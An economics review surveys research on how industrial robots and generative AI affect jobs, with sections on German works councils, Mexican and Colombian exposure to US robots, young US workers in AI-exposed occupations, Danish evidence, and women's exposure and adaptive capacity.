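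Wages of blue-collar workers in easily automated occupations fell by about 3.5% after robots arrived, but not in plants with a works council, according to *Technologisation*, a summary by ZEW, the research institute that published the study. Findeisen and colleagues also found that councils limited the earnings gains of better-placed workers outside production, who therefore bore part of the cost.

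Findeisen and colleagues found no sign that works councils, which protect jobs, discourage German plants from buying robots. Plants with councils adopted robots as often as others, chose higher-quality ones and had faster productivity growth afterwards. In the United States, The Century Foundation reports much lower robot intensity in highly unionised states. This is weak evidence that unions kept robots out, because it compares whole states with different industries.

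Training is plausibly part of the explanation, because workers can only move to another job in the plant if they can do it. The share of employees in training is normally about 5 percentage points higher in plants with works councils. While plants are introducing robots, the gap grows to 14.5 points, according to Böckler Impuls (2025), a German magazine on labour research. The councils may have caused the extra training, but employees choose whether to elect one, so plants with councils may differ in other ways too.

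Works councils also mattered less when labour was scarce. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that firms have their own reasons to keep and retrain workers they cannot easily replace. Works councils therefore help workers most when employers can easily replace them. Evidence on collective bargaining is consistent with this. Dauth and colleagues found that manufacturing losses were concentrated in areas with weaker unions.

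Strong exports might also explain the German result. If the industries that bought robots were also exporting more, they would have needed more staff for other tasks. Dauth and colleagues tested this by controlling for growth in trade with China and eastern Europe, Germany's biggest trade shock of the period. The estimated effect of robots on total employment barely changed and stayed close to zero.

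A coincidental boom in those markets is therefore unlikely to have hidden a large job loss. Exports may still have been part of how German industry adjusted, because robots may themselves have reduced costs and so helped firms sell more abroad, including to countries the control does not cover.

None of this fully explains the new service jobs. A works council can keep a machine operator employed, but it cannot create a job at an engineering consultancy. Dauth and colleagues think that firms that automated bought more services from other local businesses. Job security may also have helped, since workers who kept their wages could go on spending them, but this is conjecture. Works councils may also have added to the burden on young people, because a firm that needs fewer production workers and cannot easily dismiss the ones it has can still stop recruiting.

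### Mexico: competing with robots across the border

American robots could also affect workers in countries that had few robots. Since 1965, Mexico has let factories called maquiladoras import parts free of tariffs, assemble them and export the finished goods, mostly to the United States. Their share of Mexican manufacturing jobs rose from 4% in 1980 to 28% in 2002. Robots do assembly well, so an American firm that automated it had less reason to pay for it in Mexico.

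Robots in American factories could reduce or increase trade with Mexico. They may replace assembly work done in Mexico, but a more productive American factory may also buy more Mexican components, and cheaper American parts may help Mexican exporters. Economists therefore had to find out whether the losses outweighed the gains.

Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, estimated how robots in the United States affected employment in Mexican commuting zones between 1990 and 2015. He calculated each zone's exposure from its export jobs in each industry, the robots that the same industry added in the United States, and how much American firms in that industry relied on Mexican imports. In a zone with average exposure, growth in the share of people in work was 0.43 percentage points lower than it would have been without American robots. That amounts to about 270,000 fewer jobs nationally. Men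 lost more than women, and machine operators with little education lost most.

Faber found reductions of similar size in exports and in the number of exporting factories. He notes that his results do not show whether firms closed plants in Mexico and reopened them at home, as the word "reshoring" suggests, or simply sent less new work to Mexico.

Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, studied the United States and Mexico from 2004 to 2014. They estimated that one more robot per thousand American workers, about twice the actual increase, lowered growth in exports per worker from Mexico to the United States by 6.7%. But they found no effect on overall wage employment in Mexico.

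| | Faber | Artuc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2015 | 2004–2014 |
| Basis of a place's exposure | Export jobs as a share of all local jobs, 1990 | Mix of goods in local exports to the United States, 2004 |
| Exports to the United States | Lower | Growth 6.7% lower per robot per 1,000 US workers |
| Overall employment | About 270,000 fewer jobs | No detectable change |

Much of the disagreement could come from how the studies measure exposure. Suppose two Mexican towns export only cars. In one, half of workers make cars for export, and in the other only 5% do. Artuc and colleagues would give both towns the same exposure, because they export the same goods. Faber would give the first town ten times the exposure of the second. Artuc and colleagues' measure suits a study of export growth, but it is less suited to detecting job losses, because a town can score highly even if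 few of its people work in export plants.

The studies also cover different periods. Faber's begins before the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 and covers both the boom in exporting factories that followed and their decline from the early 2000s. He measured each place's exposure by the jobs it had before robots were common. The other study begins in 2004, when industries exposed to robots may already have shrunk. If so, it would miss some of the losses.

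Artuc and colleagues had better trade data, drawn from tax records of each municipality's exports. They criticised an earlier version of Faber's study for assigning national export figures to localities and for using census samples that can be unreliable in small places. Neither study is clearly superior. Both found that American robots reduced Mexican exports, but the total number of jobs lost is much less certain.

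Artuc and colleagues found that manufacturing employment fell in areas where many jobs were easy to automate and rose in the others, and that the two changes cancelled out on average. They suggest that the areas that gained jobs may have had more skilled workers, who could help firms adopt new technology and respond to the competition.

### Colombia and the cushion of informal work

Colombia had only 124 robots of its own in 2016, so any effect of robots on jobs there almost certainly came from abroad. This makes the effect of foreign robots easier to isolate in Colombia than in Mexico. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler, Kugler and colleagues, 2020) uses social security records from 2011 to 2016 to estimate that the 70,000 robots American firms added in those years eliminated between 63,000 and 100,000 formal jobs in Colombia. The losses were greater for women, older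 workers and employees of small and medium-sized firms.

Much of this changes in a later version, the November 2025 slides *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries*, in which Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025) followed 2.9 million workers from 2009 to 2016. Workers in highly exposed industries earned 1.4% less over the period than workers in industries with little exposure, but they did not clearly spend less time employed. Pay losses did not differ significantly between men and women. Older workers still lost more than younger ones, and the largest losses were now among high earners and employees of large firms.

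The two versions measure slightly different things. The newer one follows people who already had formal jobs, so it leaves out anyone firms would have hired later. It found fewer hirings and fewer departures among the workers it followed, which resembles the German pattern of existing workers keeping their jobs. The larger losses for older workers therefore seem fairly well established, but those for women do not.

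The explanation that American factories were taking work back is also less certain than it was. It fit the 2020 study, which found the biggest effects in manufacturing. In the newer results, however, Colombian exports fell mainly in the primary sector, which covers activities such as farming and mining and uses few robots.

The 2020 study found smaller losses of formal employment in places with more informal workers, whose jobs or businesses are outside the social security system. Kugler and colleagues suggest that informal work softened the impact of robots. Artuc and colleagues found a similar effect from robots used within Mexico, which reduced wage employment but not total employment because displaced workers became self-employed, took day labour or worked for their families.

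In *The impact of robots in Latin America*, Brambilla, César and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of robots used in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico between 2004 and 2016. A typical year's increase in a district's exposure to robots raised unemployment by 0.10 percentage points and the share of employees in informal jobs by 0.23 points, relative to less exposed districts. Young and semi-skilled workers were the most affected. The robots mainly replaced formal jobs, probably because the large firms that can afford robots are also the ones that hire formally.

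People in informal work are not counted as unemployed, but they usually work on worse terms than formal workers. At the start of the study, average informal wages were about half of formal wages in Argentina and Brazil, and about three-fifths in Mexico. These averages describe different people, so they do not show how much a displaced worker lost. Informal employees also had no right to a contributory pension. If most displaced workers turn to informal jobs, a country's employment can remain stable while many of its people become poorer and less secure.

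Robots installed in a country do not always reduce its overall employment. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Bank estimate that robots created about 2 million jobs for higher-skilled workers in five Southeast Asian countries between 2018 and 2022, and displaced about 1.4 million lower-skilled workers. This is a net gain in jobs, but an assembly worker who lost a job may not have qualified for any of the new ones.

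### From factory towns to office cities

The places most exposed to AI differ from those most exposed to robots. Robots do physical, repetitive work, which is common in manufacturing regions, while generative AI is best at office work, which is concentrated in cities. About 32% of urban workers in richer countries are exposed to generative AI, compared with 21% of rural workers, according to figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that Tran and colleagues cite.

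Exposure to AI also varies within cities. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) maps it across neighbourhoods from 2018 to 2024. The most exposed areas were central districts with many technology firms, finance and other knowledge-intensive services, and AI-related employment became more concentrated there over time. The least exposed were on the outskirts, in old industrial districts and conservation zones. Some industrial suburbs with little exposure to AI may earlier have been among the places most exposed to robots.

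The Beijing study treats low exposure to AI as a disadvantage. It describes parts of the outskirts as a possible poverty trap, where workers neither use AI nor have surroundings that would help them learn better-paid work. Low exposure is a disadvantage if AI mostly makes office workers more productive, but the outskirts are safer if AI mostly replaces those workers, and a map of exposure does not show which is happening.

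Losing a job probably hurts rural workers more than urban workers. Tran and colleagues point out that a displaced worker in a small town has fewer vacancies to apply for, and that employers tend to create new kinds of work in cities. Rural areas also have weaker internet connections and fewer people with the skills to benefit from AI.

Evidence on actual losses is much thinner. Tran and colleagues report that automation reduces employment most in rural areas while AI raises wages, mainly in cities, but this comes from an illustrative set of 120 regions, so it is not a finding about real places. They also cite Huang (2024), who found that employment in American commuting zones fell more between 2010 and 2021 where exposure to AI was higher. The losses were concentrated in manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skill occupations. Nearly all of that period came before generative AI, and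 the pattern looks more like the one for robots than the one in newer maps of exposed office work.

Researchers can calculate a city's exposure to AI in the same way as a country's, but the weakness of the shift-share method remains. Cities with a lot of office work also have more people working from home and more jobs in technology firms, which hire and fire in waves. Researchers who compared these cities with farming regions could mistake the effects of remote work or of technology firms' hiring and firing for an effect of AI.

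The robot studies also suggest that AI could harm people whose own tasks it does not take over. Trade could spread the harm to foreign call centres, much as it spread the effects of American robots to the maquiladoras. A hairdresser in a business district could also lose customers if nearby offices employed fewer people.

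## Young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States

The clearest sign so far that generative AI may be reducing employment in the United States is among people in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, first published in August 2025 and revised in August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to compare employment in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. They call this a description of what happened, not an estimate of AI's effect, and economists still disagree about how much of the gap AI caused.

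### Calculating the 19% gap

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a balanced panel, which includes only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Without this restriction, the employees of a firm that became an ADP client in 2024 would look like new hires. The panel has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

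Occupations were divided into five groups, or quintiles, ranked mainly by the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed quintiles employed about 57% of these young workers at the start, which implies that the age group's total employment fell by about 2%.

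| | More exposed | Less exposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, November 2022 | 570 | 430 | 1,000 |
| Change to June 2026 | −11% | +10% | −2% |
| Young workers, June 2026 | 507 | 473 | 980 |
| If the more exposed jobs had also grown by 10% | 627 | 473 | 1,100 |

The gap is the shortfall in the more exposed occupations (627 − 507 = 120) as a share of the 627 there would have been:

gap = 1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

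Of the 120 missing jobs in this example, 63 reflect a fall in employment and 57 reflect growth that never happened, so the 19% does not mean that one in five young workers in exposed jobs was laid off. The figures also do not track individuals, so they cannot show whether people who would have become programmers or customer service agents took the extra jobs in less exposed occupations.

The same calculation gave a gap of 15% with data to July 2025, so the gap widened by about four percentage points in a year. Earlier versions of the study reported headline gaps of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a regression that compared jobs within the same firm, so they are not directly comparable with the 19%.

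### Fewer openings for beginners

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that AI has displaced workers across the economy. Total employment in the panel grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% even in the most exposed quintile. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the more exposed occupations rose by about 10%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the panel, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total.

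Young workers lost ground because firms hired fewer of them. Departures fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed. Layoffs would have produced the opposite pattern. In this respect, the effect resembles that of robots in German factories more than that of the dial telephone.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the link between AI and employment depends on how people use AI. They used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude, which are sorted by whether the user hands a task over to the model (automation) or works on it with the model's help. In occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over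 40. Where people mainly used Claude to help them work, young workers' employment showed no such decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

The concentration of employment declines among young workers in occupations where people delegate their tasks to an AI model is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, since a general downturn would not obviously affect those occupations more than others. But the data cover only one company's users, and they show how people use AI now, not how it affected an employer's decision to cancel a graduate scheme two years ago.

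Base pay has hardly changed. The average could be misleading if firms stopped hiring low-paid beginners and kept their better-paid colleagues, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires. Differences by exposure to AI were small in both groups. This may be because employers are slow to cut wages, or because AI is raising the value of some tasks while lowering that of others. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

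### Why experience might protect workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose an explanation based on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge can be learned from textbooks, courses and written procedures, and language models have learned from a great deal of the same text. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and working alongside others. For example, a new accounting graduate knows the rules for recording a lease, while a colleague with fifteen years' experience also knows which clients tend to forget to mention one. If a model can apply the rules, the firm needs the graduate less, but the colleague may become more productive.

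To test this, they built an index of each kind of knowledge for every occupation. The codified index relies mostly on how much formal education an occupation requires, and the tacit index on required experience and on-the-job training. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge.

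The second result holds when the researchers account for how many workers in an occupation have degrees, but the first is no longer statistically significant. The evidence that tacit knowledge helps older workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that codified knowledge makes young workers replaceable. Experience also seems to offer less protection in occupations that few graduates enter, where employment differs by exposure up to age 30.

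### Interest rates and timing

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. By June 2023, nearly half of the total decline for young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with security guarantees for businesses, until that August. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

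Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates instead. The Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022, just as job postings began to fall. About 38% of workers in the quintile most exposed to AI are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

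A general hiring freeze could also look like a decline specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for one year it hires nobody and lays nobody off. At the end of the year it has no 22-year-olds, so the 22-to-25 group has shrunk by a quarter. Each older group is the same size as before, because as many people have aged into it as out of it. The absence of a gap among experienced workers is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because a slump that affected hiring at all ages could produce it too.

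In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the payroll researchers replied that occupations with high exposure to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. When they added interest-rate sensitivity to their estimates in the August revision, the decline for the most exposed young workers relative to the least exposed stayed at 18 points. However, their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

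They conceded more about timing. When they controlled for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. A start in 2024 fits the pace of AI adoption by businesses much better than one in late 2022. But the estimates with firm controls have since proved sensitive to corrections in the data, so they cannot date the start very precisely.

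Interest rates explain recent years less well, because the gap kept widening until at least mid-2026, even as rates stabilised and then fell. The ageing effect does not easily explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. Hiring patterns in these groups differ less between exposed and unexposed jobs, so a general hiring freeze should not have produced such a gap.

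### The pandemic, education and remote work

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was already moving differently before ChatGPT. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, probably because office staff could work from home when restaurants and shops closed. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. By November 2022, the first 13 points of that fall had roughly cancelled the pandemic gain. The other 17 or so came afterwards, so a return to pre-pandemic levels cannot explain them, though something else that began during the pandemic still could.

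One possible explanation for the decline is education, since exposed occupations employ more graduates, whose studies the pandemic disrupted. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the decline for the most exposed young workers halved, from 18 points to 9. In their panel of firms observed since 2021, it shrank from 19 points to 6, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

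It is hard to say which estimate is better. If something unrelated to AI has reduced demand for graduates, the larger estimate includes a decline that AI did not cause. But if AI replaces the knowledge people acquire at university, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The two explanations are also hard to separate in the data, because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates. Comparing only occupations with few graduates is a partial check, and among these the more exposed ones still did worse.

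Remote work is another possible explanation, since it may make beginners harder to train and supervise. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that much of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of juniors disappeared once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure of remote work and found only a small change, from 18 points to 15. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used data from job postings and professional profiles on social media.

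The decline for exposed young workers was also steepest in states where people use Claude most relative to the workforce. That is what one would expect if AI were the cause, but these states may also have more remote workers and more technology firms.

### Other American data

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and more of their employees work in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. In the ADP panel, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the relative fall was only 2 points, with a margin of error ranging from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise.

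In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points. They disagree mainly on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs gained 25 points on the others in the survey but lost 7 in the ADP panel. Part of this difference may come from the Census Bureau's new method for counting immigrants, which changed the survey's weights. Even so, applying the 19% gap to all young Americans would probably exaggerate the loss. For example, a graduate turned down by a large insurer may find a job at a small firm that does not use ADP.

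Records that employers submit to the government give a result in between. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used them to compare industries in each state by exposure to AI. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries and remained stable in less exposed ones. Lower hiring was again the main reason. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, and also found some shifts in trend around the start of the pandemic.

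In these records, hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out. The timing suggests that AI was the cause, but this explanation is open to Iscenko and Curto Millet's objection that firms could not have reorganised their work so quickly. Employers might have reduced hiring before AI replaced anyone because they expected it to do the work later, but none of these sources records their reasons.

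A generally weak job market would also hurt people looking for their first job more than people who already have one. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* treats the low overall hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. In a study reported by Higher Ed Dive, the economists Rodgers and Kassens attribute roughly a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. This demand affects young people by changing what employers require of applicants, rather than by automating tasks.

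### Denmark: comparing employers that use AI

All these American studies infer AI's effect from how exposed an occupation or industry is. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead identified which employers had adopted AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations including software development, customer support and accounting. They linked the answers to official records of jobs and pay, then compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots with similar ones that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

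Denmark had the same overall pattern as the United States, with fewer young workers in several exposed occupations. But the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The estimates rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in these workplaces' share of early-career staff. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so their adoption could have lowered the overall share by at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so other causes account for more than three-quarters of it.

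Chatbots did not change average earnings or hours by more than 2%. Employers mostly adjusted by changing workers' tasks. Around 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with an active AI policy reported new tasks, such as checking the model's output, and most users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

This is the most direct evidence against AI as the main cause, at least for the early part of the decline, but it has two important limits. As Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge, the comparison would miss the effect of AI at a firm that stopped recruiting because it expected AI to improve but did not encourage anyone to use a chatbot. The records also end in December 2024, when models could answer questions and draft text but were much less able to carry out long tasks alone than those of 2026.

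Roberto Iacono and Dennis Facius examined records of all Norwegian employers and employees up to March 2025 and found no solid evidence that AI had displaced young workers in exposed occupations, according to NTNU, Iacono's university. Like the other Nordic dataset, these records are limited because they end before the gap in the US ADP data grew from 15% to 19%.

### The white-collar jobs that nobody filled

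The shortfall in hiring may now extend beyond people in their early twenties. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

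The 1.5 million shortfall is the difference between about 31.9 million actual jobs and a trend line at 33.4 million, so it assumes that growth would have continued at its old pace. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it. Exposed occupations grew in the ADP panel despite the national fall, which may be because the panel includes only firms that stayed in business throughout, and these tend to grow faster than average.

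The report's figures on job postings are more direct evidence about beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. Iscenko and Curto Millet, using data to August 2025, found that postings for junior and senior roles fell roughly in parallel, which was evidence against the idea that employers were replacing juniors in particular. The newer figures suggest that this pattern may have changed, although the two studies define entry-level jobs and exposure to AI differently.

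### What a poor start costs

Nobody has yet followed these young people long enough to measure the lasting effect on their earnings, but economists have studied people who left university during recessions. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, tracked male graduates in Canada. Those who graduated in a typical recession, with unemployment about 5 percentage points higher, at first earned around 9% less than those who graduated in better times. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. If the loss shrank steadily, it would total nearly half a year's pay.

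In the United States, the effect may last longer. Kahn (2010), in *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy*, found that white men who graduated into the recession of the early 1980s still had lower wages 15 years later. Schwandt and von Wachter (2019), in *Unlucky Cohorts*, studied all entrants to the American labour market and found larger losses among less educated and non-white entrants.

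The Canadian graduates lost income mainly because they started at lower-paying employers, and they caught up by moving to better ones. Better employers start recruiting again when a recession ends, but if AI permanently reduces the need for beginners, those openings may not come back. However, the American economy has not been in a recession, and young people's employment in less exposed occupations has been growing, so graduates have more alternatives than in a general slump.

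AI might also make it easier to change occupations. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But these workers already had jobs, and someone who never gets a first job also misses the practice that builds tacit knowledge. If firms hire few beginners for several years, they will eventually have fewer of the experienced workers whom AI seems to help.

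## Women in office work

In most countries, a larger share of women than of men work in offices and shops, where language models can do more of the tasks than on farms or building sites. Murugan and colleagues calculated their exposure index separately for each sex in 138 countries and found that women were more exposed in 126 of them. In the median country, the gap equals 13.7% of national exposure. Whether AI will also harm women more depends on how easily people who lose their jobs can find new ones, and there is little sign so far that exposure has caused women to lose more work than men have.

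### Where the exposure gap comes from

The index gives an occupation the same score whoever does it, so the gap can only come from women and men having different jobs. To find out which jobs matter, Murugan and colleagues compared countries with large and small gaps. Differences between women's and men's shares of white-collar work (managers, professionals, technicians and clerks) explain 50.3% of the variation in the gap between countries. Adding sales work raises this to 87.8%. Murugan and colleagues consider sales a borderline case and exclude it from white-collar work, but AI can do a fair amount of it too. Both percentages refer to variation between countries, so they do not mean that white-collar work accounts for half of the gap in each country.

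| | Women's exposure | Men's exposure | Gap as a share of national exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 0.317 | 0.228 | +34% |
| Philippines | 0.296 | 0.221 | +30% |
| India | 0.200 | 0.224 | −11% |
| Pakistan | 0.197 | 0.234 | −16% |

Women in the Philippines and Jamaica tend to work in services and sales, clerical jobs and the professions. In Pakistan and India, women more often work on farms or in household businesses, where AI can do little.

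The low score for Pakistani women mostly reflects how few of them have office jobs. It also excludes women who are not employed. Pakistan's score for all workers is 0.225, much closer to the men's score than the women's, which implies that women make up only about a quarter of the workforce. The same calculation gives about 40% for the Philippines. In the United States, the growth of clerical work gave young women an alternative to working as telephone operators. If AI stops clerical work from growing in Pakistan before many women enter it, women there will lose an opportunity that an exposure index cannot measure.

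The gap between women and men is much wider for the most exposed jobs than for average exposure. Fortune (2025) reported ILO estimates that 9.6% of women's jobs in high-income countries are at the highest risk of automation, compared with 3.5% of men's. Many of these jobs are clerical, and women held at least 93% of secretarial and administrative assistant jobs in the United States between 2000 and 2019. An ILO brief of March 2026, which counted occupations instead of workers, classed 29% of female-dominated occupations and 16% of male-dominated ones as exposed, according to Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report*.

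### Who could find other work

A secretary and a financial analyst may be equally exposed to AI but have very different prospects if they lose their jobs. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of adaptive capacity to measure this difference. It covers 356 occupations, which employ about 96% of American workers, and has four equally weighted components:

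- **Savings:** the median worker's wealth, leaving out equity in homes, businesses and vehicles, and subtracting unsecured debt.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Local job market:** how densely jobs are packed into the areas where the occupation's workers are.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which counts against the occupation.

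These components have different units, so Manning and Aguirre converted each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which an occupation is above or below average. They then took the mean, reversing the sign for age:

score = (z_savings + z_skills + z_density − z_55+) / 4

Suppose an occupation is 0.4 below average on savings, 0.2 below on skills and 0.2 below on density, and its share of older workers is 0.8 above average. Its score is (−0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.8)/4 = −0.4. The last step ranks occupations by score and converts each rank to a percentile, so an occupation with a capacity of 14 scores higher than the occupations of only 14% of American workers.

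Manning and Aguirre count 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million (4.2% of all workers in the sample) work in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. If adaptive capacity were unrelated to exposure, about 9.3 million would be in that bottom quarter.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (percentile) | Workers |
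|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants* | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

*Except legal, medical and executive.

The first three occupations in the table account for more than four-fifths of the 6.1 million. About 5.2 million of them, or 86%, are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the Brookings Institution.

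The largest numbers of these workers live in big cities, but the highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. Technology centres have low shares, at 2.9% in San Jose and 3.1% in Seattle. The share is between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine out of ten of the 927 areas studied, so these workers are much more evenly spread than the factory workers who faced competition from robots.

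Exposed professionals score well mainly because of their savings and where they live. Across occupations, exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with the density of the local job market, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Workers in exposed occupations are also slightly older, which lowers their scores.

The professionals' advantage is less secure than it looks because savings are an important part of it. People with savings can search for work longer and with less hardship, but most of the studies that Manning and Aguirre review find that savings have little or no effect on the pay of the next job. A marketing manager with a year's savings may avoid hardship and still end up earning much less. Transferable skills could also lose value if AI reduces demand in many occupations at once, because the other jobs an analyst could move into may be shrinking too.

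The figure of 6.1 million depends on the method. Another version of the study, covering 300 occupations, estimates 3.3 million, or 2.5% of workers. In both versions, these workers are concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs, and that finding is probably more reliable than either total. The index scores each occupation as a whole, so a secretary with a large inheritance gets the same score as one with credit card debt.

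### Age, education and race

Older workers have more trouble after losing a job, whatever the cause. Manning and Aguirre cite Farber (2017), who found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35 to 44. They also cite Gathmann and colleagues (2020), who found that workers aged 51 to 65 still had lower employment four years after a mass layoff, while workers under 50 had almost no lasting loss. Older workers were less willing or able to move.

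Although older office workers are at greater risk if they lose their jobs, AI does not yet seem to have reduced older workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI from November 2022 to June 2026. Among workers aged 50 and over, employment grew by 0.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, a difference well within the margin of error.

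Studies disagree on whether better-educated workers lose more or less when they are displaced. In one study that Manning and Aguirre cite, wages after displacement fell by 20% for people with a bachelor's degree and by 3% for those who had not finished high school, perhaps because graduates had more training that was useful only to their old employer. But Athey and colleagues (2024) found smaller earnings losses among better-educated workers in Sweden. A degree may make it easier to find a new job, but not necessarily one that pays as well.

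Much less is known about race. Manning and Aguirre do not break down their results by race, and Murugan and colleagues divide workers only by sex. An index of occupations cannot fill this gap. If Black secretaries have saved less than white secretaries, for instance, the index overstates how well Black secretaries could cope, because it gives both groups the savings of the median secretary.

### Do women use AI less?

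Women may also benefit less from AI if they use it less. Cranney, Delecourt and Koning (2026) combined 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Among about 319,000 people in studies that covered both sexes, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI, so men were 22% more likely to use it. Ethier (2026) reports in *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* that the gap has narrowed but has stayed at around 16% since early 2025.

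Other recent figures suggest near equality. OpenAI estimated that men made up as many as 80% of ChatGPT's users in the weeks after its release. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) reported that by June 2025 people with typically female names used it slightly more than those with typically male names, though names are a rough guide to sex. In the United States, Pew Research found usage rates of 50% for men and 47% for women in 2026, up from 39% and 28% two years earlier. EMARKETER's *GenAI use reaches parity across genders as daily habits diverge* describes these as rates of daily use, but they fit much better with the 49% of adults who told Pew they had ever used a chatbot.

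The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Some surveys count a person who has tried ChatGPT once the same as one who uses it all day. Cranney and colleagues also examined web traffic to the ten most visited AI tools and found that women spent less time on them than men, and that the gap was wider for the most advanced products. Women may therefore have nearly caught up with men in trying AI, at least in the United States, while still using it less.

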